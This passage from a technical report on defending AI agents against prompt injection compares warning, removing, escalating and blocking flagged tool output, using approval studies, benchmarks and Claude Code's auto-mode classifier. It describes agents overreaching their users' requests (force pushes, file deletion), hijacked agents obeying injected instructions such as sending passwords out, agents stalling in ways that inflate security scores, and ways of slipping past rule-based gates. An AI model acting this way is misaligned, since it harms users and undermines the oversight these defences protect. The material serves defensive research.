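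A policy then decides which calls can run. Consequential calls, such as payments, need a trusted context. Some calls that send data out can also run if every recipient is allowed to read that data. The software asks a person about any call that breaks the policy. This check doesn't use a detector, so it doesn't depend on whether the text looks like an attack.

An earlier system called FIDES avoids some of these questions by storing untrusted tool outputs in variables. The agent can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or ask a separate, isolated model to extract a value. Prudentia adds three things:

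- The agent can see the labels and the policy, so it can plan around them.
- It has to explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so.
- It can ask the user to endorse the contents, which relabels them as trusted.

Suppose a user asks the agent to complete a ten-item to-do list that arrived by email, and each item requires a consequential tool call. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, the user has to approve all ten calls, whereas endorsing the email covers them with one decision. The agent can read untrusted text without asking when no consequential call will follow, such as when it only has to summarise appointments.

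Kolluri and colleagues define human-review load as the total number of times the agent would need a person across the harmless tasks it completes. They assume the person approves every request. They also measure TCR@k, the share of all tasks completed with at most k requests each, so TCR@0 is the share completed without asking anyone.

The table shows results for AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives the human-review load, the share of tasks completed with unlimited approvals, and the share completed without any.

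| Agent's model | Approval for every consequential call | Basic tracking | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 / 72.2% / 28.0% | 39.4 / 72.2% / 38.4% | 7.8 / 56.3% / 50.3% | 23.8 / 61.4% / 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 / 62.5% / 24.3% | 32.4 / 62.5% / 35.5% | 18.8 / 64.3% / 50.1% | 16.4 / 69.8% / 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 / 70.1% / 32.8% | 34.6 / 70.1% / 42.5% | 36.8 / 75.7% / 53.2% | 19.2 / 73.2% / 59.4% |
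| GPT-5 | 52.0 / 72.3% / 35.1% | 40.4 / 72.3% / 43.4% | 41.3 / 78.9% / 57.1% | 7.3 / 80.0% / 72.7% |

Basic tracking reduced the load by a factor of up to 1.5, from 48.2 to 32.4 with o3-mini, and completion stayed the same. With GPT-5, it reduced the load by a factor of about 1.3. Prudentia reduced GPT-5's load much further, to 7.3.

GPT-4o is an exception. With this model, Prudentia asked for help about three times as often as FIDES. This is partly because Prudentia completed more tasks and the totals count only requests from completed tasks, but it also made more requests per completed task (about 0.4 against 0.14). Running GPT-4o with Prudentia also cost roughly 4 to 10 times as much as running it with basic tracking, although Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

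These tasks need few approvals in any case. Even with approval required for every consequential call, o3-mini averaged about 0.8 requests per completed task. The savings would matter more to someone supervising an agent all day.

On WASP, which tests browser agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, the basic agent averaged 1.0 to 3.7 requests per task, depending on the model and site. Prudentia needed none. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15–61% of cases and never diverted Prudentia. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so Prudentia could complete them without reading the attacker's text. These results are weak evidence about tasks that require the agent to act on what a stranger wrote.

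Endorsement also makes a mistake more serious. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list, a person who approves calls one at a time gets a separate prompt for that item, with its own recipient. A person who endorses the whole email has to spot the item in the list, and gets no prompt when the agent acts on it. Kolluri and colleagues did not test either kind of prompt on people, so the evidence that endorsement reduces the number of questions is stronger than the evidence on how well people answer them.

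### How often do people catch a bad request?

The most direct evidence comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had requested.

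People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Their approval rates varied widely with the type of overreach:

| Action beyond the request | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
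| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

Showing fewer prompts did not help. In a second group, a model handled eight actions automatically and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Participants in a third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about.

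In Yan's study, the overreach came from the agent itself, and some of it looked helpful. An injected payment to a stranger might be easier to spot than an unnecessary call to the airport. The first group spent an average of only 142 seconds on their decisions, so the study does not measure how people respond after weeks of prompts.

Attacks can be much harder to notice when they change the agent's work rather than its actions. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks with secretly compromised agents. One agent, for example, ranked job candidates after reading a CV with hidden instructions. People noticed something unusual at a rate of 8.6% with a disclaimer at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside each reply, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious.

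The interrupting alert worked best when the output was easy to check. Compared with the disclaimer, it raised the rate from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 7.9% to 15% for a travel plan. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of group sizes, so these differences are approximate. Li and colleagues asked people afterwards what they had noticed, rather than asking them to approve or reject something.

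People's confidence and speed are poor substitutes for measuring their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident while missing its silent defects. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but barely changed their final accuracy.

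### Does a 93% approval rate show fatigue?

Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Approval fatigue could explain the 93% figure, but so could careful reviewers receiving mostly reasonable requests.

In Yan's study, 39% of the requests were overreach. If only 2% had been, people with the same error rates would have approved 93% of all requests, including two-fifths of the bad ones. A reviewer who made no mistakes would also approve 93% if 7% of the requests were bad. We can't tell these reviewers apart without knowing how many bad requests they approved, and Anthropic doesn't report that number.

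Changes over time are more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The reviews came from 400 people who had each done at least ten. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period.

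This pattern suggests declining scrutiny, but the agents may have written better code, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they cannot rule this out.

Some people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Those users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Incident reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval usually is.

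People who use automatic approval may still be paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Anthropic usage data suggesting that experienced users use automatic approval more but also interrupt their agents more. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that others may keep approving out of habit or pressure to finish. Developers should therefore be cautious about designing software to stop asking after a long series of approvals.

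### How should a benchmark score escalation?

Benchmarks usually replace the human reviewer with a rule, and the choice of rule can determine the result. Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent in 20% of attacked runs, and an action gate sends 90% of the harmful calls to a reviewer. Suppose also that each ordinary task needs two approvals and fails if the reviewer wrongly refuses either.

| Simulated reviewer | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks that survive review |
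|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2.0% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 20.0% | 100% |
| Makes errors at the rates in Yan's study | 9.3% | 89% |
| Never answers, so every pause is a failure | 2.0% | 0% |

The same gate looks excellent if we assume a perfect reviewer and worthless if we count every pause as a failure. The third row is more realistic, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the same rates apply to injected actions.

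Published tests differ in the same way. In the AgentDojo experiments, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any consequential call caused by an injection, so no attack can succeed. On WASP, the basic agent needed approval even to click or type, yet attacks still diverted it, which implies a reviewer who let those actions through. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) used a script that granted 4,498 approval requests. This is a reasonable way to test the agent alone, but it doesn't measure the protection a person would add.

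Liu's replay study takes the opposite approach and counts every flagged task as a failure. Kolluri and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier research, which compared protected agents that could not ask for approval with unprotected agents that in effect had unlimited approvals. Without approvals, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks with GPT-5, and the basic agent completed 35.1%. With unlimited approvals, the basic agent completed 72.3%, so comparing that figure with Prudentia's makes Prudentia seem to offer almost no benefit.

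A better test would vary the reviewer's accuracy and report the whole range. *READY or Not* (2026) does this for business agents, using the same agent runs each time. When it assumed that reviewers handled 80% of cases successfully, 318 of 496 deployment policies met their reliability targets, and those policies sent an average of 76% of cases to a person. At 90%, 469 policies met their targets and sent an average of 53%.

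The score should also allow for cases that a person should handle. *CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents, tracks the escalation rate separately from user satisfaction because an appropriate handoff is a correct outcome. A test for injections would need labels showing which flagged outputs and actions justified an interruption. Otherwise, an agent could score well by asking about everything.

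Measures of human-review load should include failed tasks too. Kolluri and colleagues exclude them because a person would probably stop an agent that was making no progress. But they saw failing agents repeatedly attempt calls that broke the policy, and in a live system someone would have to deal with at least the first few.

False-alarm rates should be reported as counts as well as percentages, to show how often people would be interrupted. In Anthropic's tests, the fast first stage of Claude Code's action classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls, and a slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%. If every false alarm went to a person, 10,000 ordinary calls would produce 850 interruptions with the first stage alone and about 40 with both.

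Operators can test their own reviewers by occasionally inserting a known bad request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this, along with tracking the time spent on each decision and the number of approvals per hour. Inserted requests are especially useful when real attacks are rare, because reviewers might otherwise see too few attacks to measure how often they catch them. Small tests are still imprecise. If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 inserted requests, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%.

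### When nobody can answer

An agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask. After repeated refusals, Claude Code normally asks the user what to do, but if it is running without an interface, it ends the process. An unanswered request has to count as a refusal, because if silence counted as approval, an attacker would only have to wait.

TCR@0, the task completion rate when the agent can't ask a person anything, is the most relevant score for unattended runs. Allowing one request per task raises GPT-5's completion rate with Prudentia from 72.7% to 79.5%, so an unattended run would fail about seven tasks in 100 that a single answer could have saved. Allowing one request adds 28 percentage points for the agent that asks about every consequential call.

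Some of those tasks can wait. The software could save the run's state, queue the proposed action and continue with any work that doesn't depend on it. A user could also review a known document, such as the to-do list, before leaving the agent alone. Neither helps if the agent finds an unexpected request overnight and the deadline passes before anyone can review it.

### High-impact actions

Guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bases the decision on possible harm. High-impact actions go to a person whatever the confidence score, while low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended, as Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reported in September 2026.

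It makes sense to require a person's approval for high-impact actions whatever the detector's score, because the score estimates how likely an attack is, not how much damage it would do. An attacker can also revise an injection until it scores as harmless. Under this rule, a large transfer to a new payee would always need approval, while a false alarm on "Password updated." would not go to a person just because it scored high.

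The rule needs a good definition of impact. Sending every shell command to a person would again create too many prompts, while approving commands by name would miss harmful code inside a routine script. The guidance recommends a policy engine that checks what each call touches and what would happen if it went wrong.

In some emergencies, a circuit breaker suspends the agent when it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. AWS's *Agentic security* also separates behaviour that software should contain immediately from behaviour that needs human judgement.

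The evidence supports using automated checks alongside human review for high-impact actions, because both miss some overreach. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what users had authorised, and Anthropic advises against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. People in Yan's study approved 40% of the overreach when they reviewed every action. A person's approval should therefore not override a rule that forbids an action, such as a ban on sending passwords to outside addresses.

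## How should a deployment choose among the responses and combine them?

The best response to a flag depends on how often flags are correct, how often the agent would obey an injection, how much harm a hijack could do and how much of the user's work the response would lose. A small expected-loss model, using only invented numbers, shows how these factors interact.

### A cost model for one flag

Suppose 5% of flagged outputs contain a real injection, and an agent that gets no warning obeys 20% of real injections. Passing a flagged output to the agent unchanged leads to a hijack 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.2). If a hijack does H dollars of harm, the average cost is 0.01H dollars per flag. If the user's task is worth $10, a response that makes 10% of tasks fail costs $1 per flag.

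| Response | Assumed effect | Expected cost per flag | Cheapest when H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | No protection | 0.01H | Under $40 |
| Warn | Prevents half of hijacks; 2% of tasks fail | 0.005H + $0.20 | $40 to $200 |
| Remove | Prevents 90% of hijacks; 10% of tasks fail | 0.001H + $1 | $200 to about $1,111 |
| Escalate | An attentive reviewer prevents 99% of hijacks; time and delay cost $2 | 0.0001H + $2 | About $1,111 to $40,000 |
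| Block | Prevents every hijack; 60% of tasks fail | $6 | Over $40,000 |

For an unwanted calendar entry that does $20 of harm, passing the output on costs $0.20 and every other response costs more. For a $5,000 transfer to a stranger, passing the output on costs $50, removing or blocking it costs $6, and asking the attentive reviewer costs $2.50.

Whether escalation is worth using depends heavily on how often the reviewer wrongly approves attacks. If the reviewer wrongly approves 30% of them, escalation costs 0.003H + $2, which is more than removal costs at every value of H. Removal then remains the cheapest response until H reaches $5,000, above which blocking is cheapest. With the other numbers unchanged, escalation is worth using only if the reviewer wrongly approves fewer than 8% of attacks. People in Yan's study approved 40% of the agent's overreach.

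The detector's precision, meaning the share of flags that are real, matters just as much. A team that doesn't know it can't tell which thresholds apply. If half the flags were real instead of 5%, and the task losses stayed the same, every threshold in the table would fall to a tenth of its value, and blocking would be cheapest for harms above $4,000. If only about 1 flag in 1,500 were real, as in the earlier web-crawl example, the thresholds would be about 75 times higher, and passing flagged outputs to the agent would be cheapest for harms up to about $3,000.

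The model omits several things that could change the answer:

- **Attackers adapt.** The model fixes the share of hijacks that each response prevents, but an attacker can revise an injection until it gets through. An attacker can also trigger a costly response on purpose.
- **Tasks can contain several flags.** A task can fail only once, but each flag can interrupt a person again, and reviewers may become less careful as the interruptions add up.
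- **Stopping has its own risks.** A blocked task can leave the user worse off than before, as with the traveller whose old flight the agent has already cancelled.
- **Hijacks can ruin the task too.** The model counts only the harm H and ignores the user's unfinished work.
- **H is often unknown when the flag appears.** The harm depends on what the agent does next, which the software can't see when it screens an email.

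The model also allows only one response per flag. Suppose the deployment warns the agent and then checks its actions with a gate that stops 80% of the remaining hijacks but adds a cost of $0.10 in wrongly refused calls. The warning and gate together cost 0.001H + $0.30, which is less than removal at any value of H. This assumes that the gate works equally well on injections that overcame the warning, but it will stop fewer of them if the most persuasive injections also lead to the most innocent-looking actions.

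### How Claude Code combines a warning with an action gate

Claude Code's auto mode is a documented example of this combination. It launched on 24 March 2026, as Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it is a middle path between asking the user to approve every command and skipping permission checks altogether. Anthropic describes this sequence in its engineering post:

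1. A probe scans each tool output. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the software adds a warning to treat it as suspect and concentrate on what the user asked for.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules allow reading files and editing files inside the project, where the user can review the changes through version control.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is a separate language model. Its first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and has instructions to err towards blocking.
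4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage examines the same input again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, the software refuses the action and tells the agent why. It also tells the agent to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the refusal.
6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software asks the user.

Auto mode therefore warns the agent about suspicious text, blocks individual actions with feedback, and escalates only after repeated refusals. When the agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier checks the second agent's actions before its report comes back. If the classifier finds a problem, the software likewise adds a warning to the report instead of discarding it.

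The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations, so neither an attacker's text nor a persuasive excuse from the agent can influence it directly. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send a project's passwords to a website for "validation". The classifier doesn't receive that file, but it can detect that the agent is sending passwords to an outside address and that the user didn't ask for this.

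Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Given only the tool calls, the classifier caught the most dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Hiding tool outputs from a classifier can make legitimate actions harder to recognize. In the banking example, the classifier would see a transfer to some account but not the account number on the bill, so it would have trouble telling the genuine payee from the attacker.

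### What the two stages gain and lose

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut false refusals from 8.5% to 0.4%. At the lower rate, if errors are independent, a session with 200 checks has a 55% chance of at least one false refusal. Ending the run on every refusal would therefore wrongly stop more than half of such sessions. In auto mode, a false refusal usually adds one retry.

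False refusals should also rarely trigger the limit of 20 if they are independent, because it would take about 5,000 checks on average to produce 20 false refusals, compared with about 235 using the first stage alone. Real errors probably cluster, though. If a company uses a storage service that the classifier doesn't recognise, the agent might run into the same refusal several times in a row.

The second stage also lets through more of the dangerous actions, raising the miss rate on Anthropic's 52 real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full classifier could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites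 a project's shared history.

These cases involved overeager agents rather than attackers, so they don't measure protection against injections. Another test used 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data elsewhere, which is closer to what an attacker might want, but the attempts were artificial. The full classifier missed 5.7% of them, compared with 1.8% for the first stage.

Whether the second stage is worth using depends on the action. If 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous, then in about 10,000 calls the second stage would prevent around 810 false refusals and let through about one more dangerous action. It is worthwhile unless that action does nearly 800 times as much harm as a false refusal. If a false refusal leads to a retry that costs five cents in computing and delay, the second stage is worthwhile only when the dangerous action would do less than about $40 of harm. A deployment could reasonably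 use both stages for ordinary commands and skip the second for actions that delete data or send it outside the company.

### What has changed since launch

On 14 August 2026, auto mode, formerly a preview, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In an update on 22 October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

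The classifier has changed too. It originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's documentation now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default. The classifier also receives extra information, such as whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that could discard them. The published error rates of 0.4% and 17% therefore describe an earlier version.

Users can now clear many refusals by stating their approval, but they must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't specify which branch the agent may overwrite. This requirement should help prevent the mistaken assumptions about consent that caused most of the earlier misses.

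In many sessions, the check now runs on the server that hosts the model. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. This prevents a failed check from counting as approval, but it also means a faulty connection can interrupt the user's work.

The limits are still three refusals in a row and 20 in total, and users can't change them. But according to the current documentation, an unattended run no longer ends when it reaches a limit; the software refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

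Letting the agent continue after a refusal saves more of the user's work when the refusal was a mistake, but it gives a hijacked or overeager agent more chances to get a dangerous action through. If every dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 84% of the time. For unattended work with serious consequences, a deployment could add its own limit that stops the run.

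### Is the classifier better than asking a person?

Apart from attack tests it commissioned, Anthropic supports the new default mainly by comparing it with human approval. In its largest experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode refused 937 of the same commands (89%).

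People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is better evidence of fatigue than the share of Claude Code's prompts that users approve, which is now 97%, up from the 93% reported earlier. The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a real company's data.

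If a reviewer approves 86% of attacks, asking a person has an expected cost of about 0.0086H + $2 in the cost model, which is worse than a warning at every value of H. Participants in Yan's study did much better, possibly because bad requests were common in that study, while each tester in Anthropic's experiment saw just one.

The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show whether people or auto mode refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a language model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

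One customer, Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is doing useful work without slowing people down, but it is weak evidence unless someone checks which refusals were correct. At a false-refusal rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checks each would include a refusal even if every action were safe.

### When a command hides its effects

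A classifier that reads only commands can miss harm in the code that a command runs, as can a person who sees only the prompt. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool would destroy a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code. Auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and blocked the necessary command in 3.9% of the safe ones.

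Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which works as follows:

1. The software saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command in a sandbox with no network access.
2. A short report lists what changed, which protected files the command read and whether it tried to contact another machine.
3. A language model compares these effects with the user's request.
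4. If it approves, the software keeps the result. If it refuses, the software restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

With Caper in place of the classifier, harm fell to 6.9% and false blocks to 2.0%. The agent safely completed 40.2% of the dangerous tasks, up from 7.8%. The improvement was smaller on SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks in which following a request carelessly can cause harm. Harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10.0%, and safe completions rose only from 44.0% to 45.5%.

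These tests used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. Wu and colleagues were also testing their own system and ran each task only once. But a further experiment supports their explanation and suggests that better evidence helps the model more than stricter instructions. Outside Claude Code, they gave the same approving model the full conversation, with and without the report. Adding the report cut the share of safe twins it blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%, and the share of dangerous tasks in which it allowed harm from 17.6% to 7.8%.

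Trying an action first makes sense when the software can undo it. The sandbox adds only about half a second to each command it allows. It can't reverse a bank transfer or a sent email, so those actions still need a decision beforehand. An attacker might also write code that is harmless in the sandbox and causes damage later, which neither benchmark tests.

### Setting a different response for each action

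A deployment can use several rules at once, with stricter responses for more dangerous actions. Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode offers five kinds:

| Rule | What the software does | Can the user's request override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule | Refuses a matching action before the classifier runs | No |
| Ask rule | Always asks a person | The person decides each time |
| Hard deny | Has the classifier refuse the action | No |
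| Soft deny | Has the classifier refuse the action unless an exception applies | Yes, if the request describes the exact action |
| Allow exception | Permits an action that a soft deny would stop | Not needed |

Sending private data outside the company is a hard deny by default, while a force push is a soft deny. A company could add an ask rule for publishing code and leave everything else to the classifier.

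Deny and ask rules match the wording of a command, so an equivalent command with different wording can bypass them. For example, an ask rule for "git push", which uploads code to a shared project, doesn't match when an option comes between the two words. The classifier uses rules written in plain English and can recognise different commands that do the same thing, but it can also misjudge them. Anthropic recommends deny rules for actions that must never run, but a team that relies on one should test it with several versions of the command.

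The source of the rules matters too. Claude Code ignores auto-mode settings stored in a project's own folder. Otherwise, a malicious project could include settings that allow its attack to run when someone downloads and uses it.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic reviewer. According to Wu and colleagues, Codex runs in a sandbox with no network access by default, and the reviewer checks only requests to go outside the workspace. This design requires fewer decisions and protects other systems, but it doesn't stop a command from deleting the user's files inside the workspace. OpenAI's Agents SDK leaves more of the choice to developers.

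### Should the response depend on the attack or the tool?

Munirathinam proposes choosing a response for each tool or each type of attack. A team might block apparent data theft, for instance, and add a warning to milder attacks. His software, prompt-shield, sorts the results of many detectors into nine attack types, such as attempts to steal data or give the model a new role. The deployment's rules refer to those types, so the team can replace a detector without rewriting them.

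This works only if the detectors recognise the different types of attack. In a small test with six attacks of each type, prompt-shield caught all six attempts to steal data, but only three to override the agent's instructions and one to reveal its hidden prompt. Munirathinam doesn't test how the responses affect users' tasks.

Choosing the response by attack type also lets the attacker partly influence it. If the deployment blocks data theft but only warns about role changes, the attacker can try to present the theft as a role change. Rewording the injection can't turn a bank transfer into a calendar search, so the proposed tool call is a better basis for the strictest rules. The attack type can still add useful information.

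In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a system that works largely this way. They gave OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, access to real test accounts for email and chat, a computer's files and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Their 169 attacks tried to steal information, run unsafe code, disable security settings or transfer money. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model and no extra defence, 27.2% of the attacks succeeded.

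The defence first scans text for known attack phrases. Before each tool call, fixed rules then decide whether to allow it, send it to a person or block it. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins. The rules consider more than the name of the tool:

- **The details of the call.** Reading an ordinary file can go ahead, while reading a private key counts as access to a secret.
- **Combinations of signs.** A command that contacts another machine and also disguises its contents is blocked, even if each sign alone would only require review.
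- **Earlier actions.** If the agent has read something sensitive, a later call that could send data elsewhere needs approval.
- **Repeated blocks.** After too many blocked calls in a session, the software blocks all further calls.

Zhao and colleagues added seven rules for sensitive resources such as the wallet, email and firewall settings. With the full defence, the attack success rate fell to zero. In 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls. The software sent eight of these calls to a person and blocked one, so it interrupted at most nine tasks, or about 7%.

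The result is promising, but both numbers were measured in ways that favour the defence. Zhao and colleagues wrote the extra rules for the same kinds of attack that they tested, and they acknowledge that those rules didn't cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks. They also report interruptions rather than the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. An agent that regularly handles money or confidential email would probably need more reviews.

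Attacks that the software sends to a person also count as stopped in the attack success rate of zero, and the results don't separate them from blocked attacks. If every attack that would have succeeded went to a reviewer, and the reviewer approved 40% as in Yan's study, the attack success rate would be about 11%.

One of the results without defences shows why a gate needs accurate information about who gave an instruction. All 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded with each of the five models tested. OpenClaw had labelled messages from other chat members as if they came from the user. A classifier that treats user messages as permission, as Claude Code's does, would be vulnerable to the same labelling mistake in the surrounding software.

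### Waiting until the agent tries to act

After flagging an output, a deployment can warn the agent, record the flag and apply stricter checks to later actions, rather than choosing its strictest response immediately. The harm is easier to estimate when the agent tries to act, because the software can then check which tool it is trying to use. LivePI's gate does part of this by including earlier detector results among its rules.

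In the banking example, the software could add a warning to the flagged bill and let the agent keep reading. The agent could look up the account balance without further approval. A payment to a familiar payee might go to the classifier, while a payment to a new one would go to a person, who would also see the original bill and the flagged passage. The software would always refuse to send the user's password to an outside address.

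If the detector wrongly flagged "Password updated.", the agent could still continue to the bill. The user might have to approve a legitimate payment, but wouldn't have to judge whether a two-word confirmation was an attack.

Waiting to ask a person until the agent is about to take a consequential action can greatly reduce interruptions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, asking about every flag would interrupt about 18% of 20-output tasks. If only a quarter of the flagged tasks later include a consequential action, waiting would cut the figure to about 4.5%.

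The delay is safe only if later checks cover every action that could do serious harm. It doesn't help when the only harm is in the agent's answer, such as a biased hotel recommendation. In those cases, the software has to deal with the suspicious text before the agent uses it, or check the answer before the user relies on it.

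## What can make a utility or security score misleading?

To choose a response to flagged tool output, a team needs to know how many attacks each response stops and how much of the agent's work it prevents. The team can measure both correctly and still misread the result, because the scores don't show why an attack failed or which tasks the agent could no longer complete.

### Inaction can look like security

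An attack fails if the agent resists it, but also if the agent does nothing. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that shows tool outputs to the agent as pictures of text, because models are less likely to follow an instruction in a picture. With the default system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero on AgentDojo, but when the researchers inspected the runs, they found that the agent had often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete.

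An attack success rate (ASR) of zero can mean that the agent paused to ask the user about an unclear payment. That can be the right decision, but the score doesn't show what the agent would do once the user told it to go ahead. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a prompt telling Claude that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. With that prompt, fixed attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases. Attacks that the testers adapted to the agents succeeded in 97.6% of the banking cases. The stronger attacks probably account for most of the difference, so these figures don't measure how much asking for clarification had lowered the ASR.

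An agent can also be too weak to carry out an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weaker ones often fail at the attacker's task even when they attempt it. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation, from five Qwen models run without a guard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in simulated business applications.

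| Agent's model | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.9% | 28.3% |

The smallest model (0.8B) has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the five, at 3.1%, but it also fails four-fifths of its ordinary tasks. The largest model has a lower ASR than the 9B model even though it completes the most tasks, which is better evidence of resistance to attacks than the smallest model's low ASR.

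Part of a benchmark can make agents look safer than they are if its tasks are too hard for them, because an agent that fails the user's task may also fail to carry out the attack. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) left out AgentDojo's office workspace because its long documents overwhelmed the agents they were testing. In 52.9% of the workspace cases, the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Including those cases would have lowered every attack success rate (ASR).

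Sometimes an agent obeys the attacker but makes a mistake. AgentDojo's standard check counts a hijacked transfer only if the money goes to the attacker's account, so an agent that miscopies the account number appears to have resisted. A defence that makes text harder to read could therefore seem more secure than it is. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues also counted attempts with wrong or missing details. For GPT-5.4 mini, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 7.7% to 12.3% with the picture defence and from 29.2% to 32.3% without it, so the defence still reduced ASR by about 20 points.

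Restoring an agent's ability to work can show whether inaction explains a low ASR, because the attacks should come back if it does. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this with long tool outputs. When they rendered each output as a single tall image, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's utility fell from 83% to 20%, and ASR fell from 12% to 1%. Splitting the text over several readable pages raised utility to 70%, but ASR stayed at 1%. Unreadable text was therefore not the main reason the attacks failed for this model.

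### One name for different measures

Studies define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues, who created the AgentDojo benchmark, exclude runs with side effects. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who used AgentDojo to study system prompts, count every completed user task, even if the attack also succeeded. UK AISI similarly describes the score in its version of AgentDojo as the share of tasks solved with injections present, and lists security separately.

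The difference matters when an agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Suppose an agent completes the user's task in 60% of attacked runs and has an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%. If the 60% excludes runs with side effects, secure completion is 60%. If it counts every completed task, it may include some or all of the hijacked runs, so secure completion could be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

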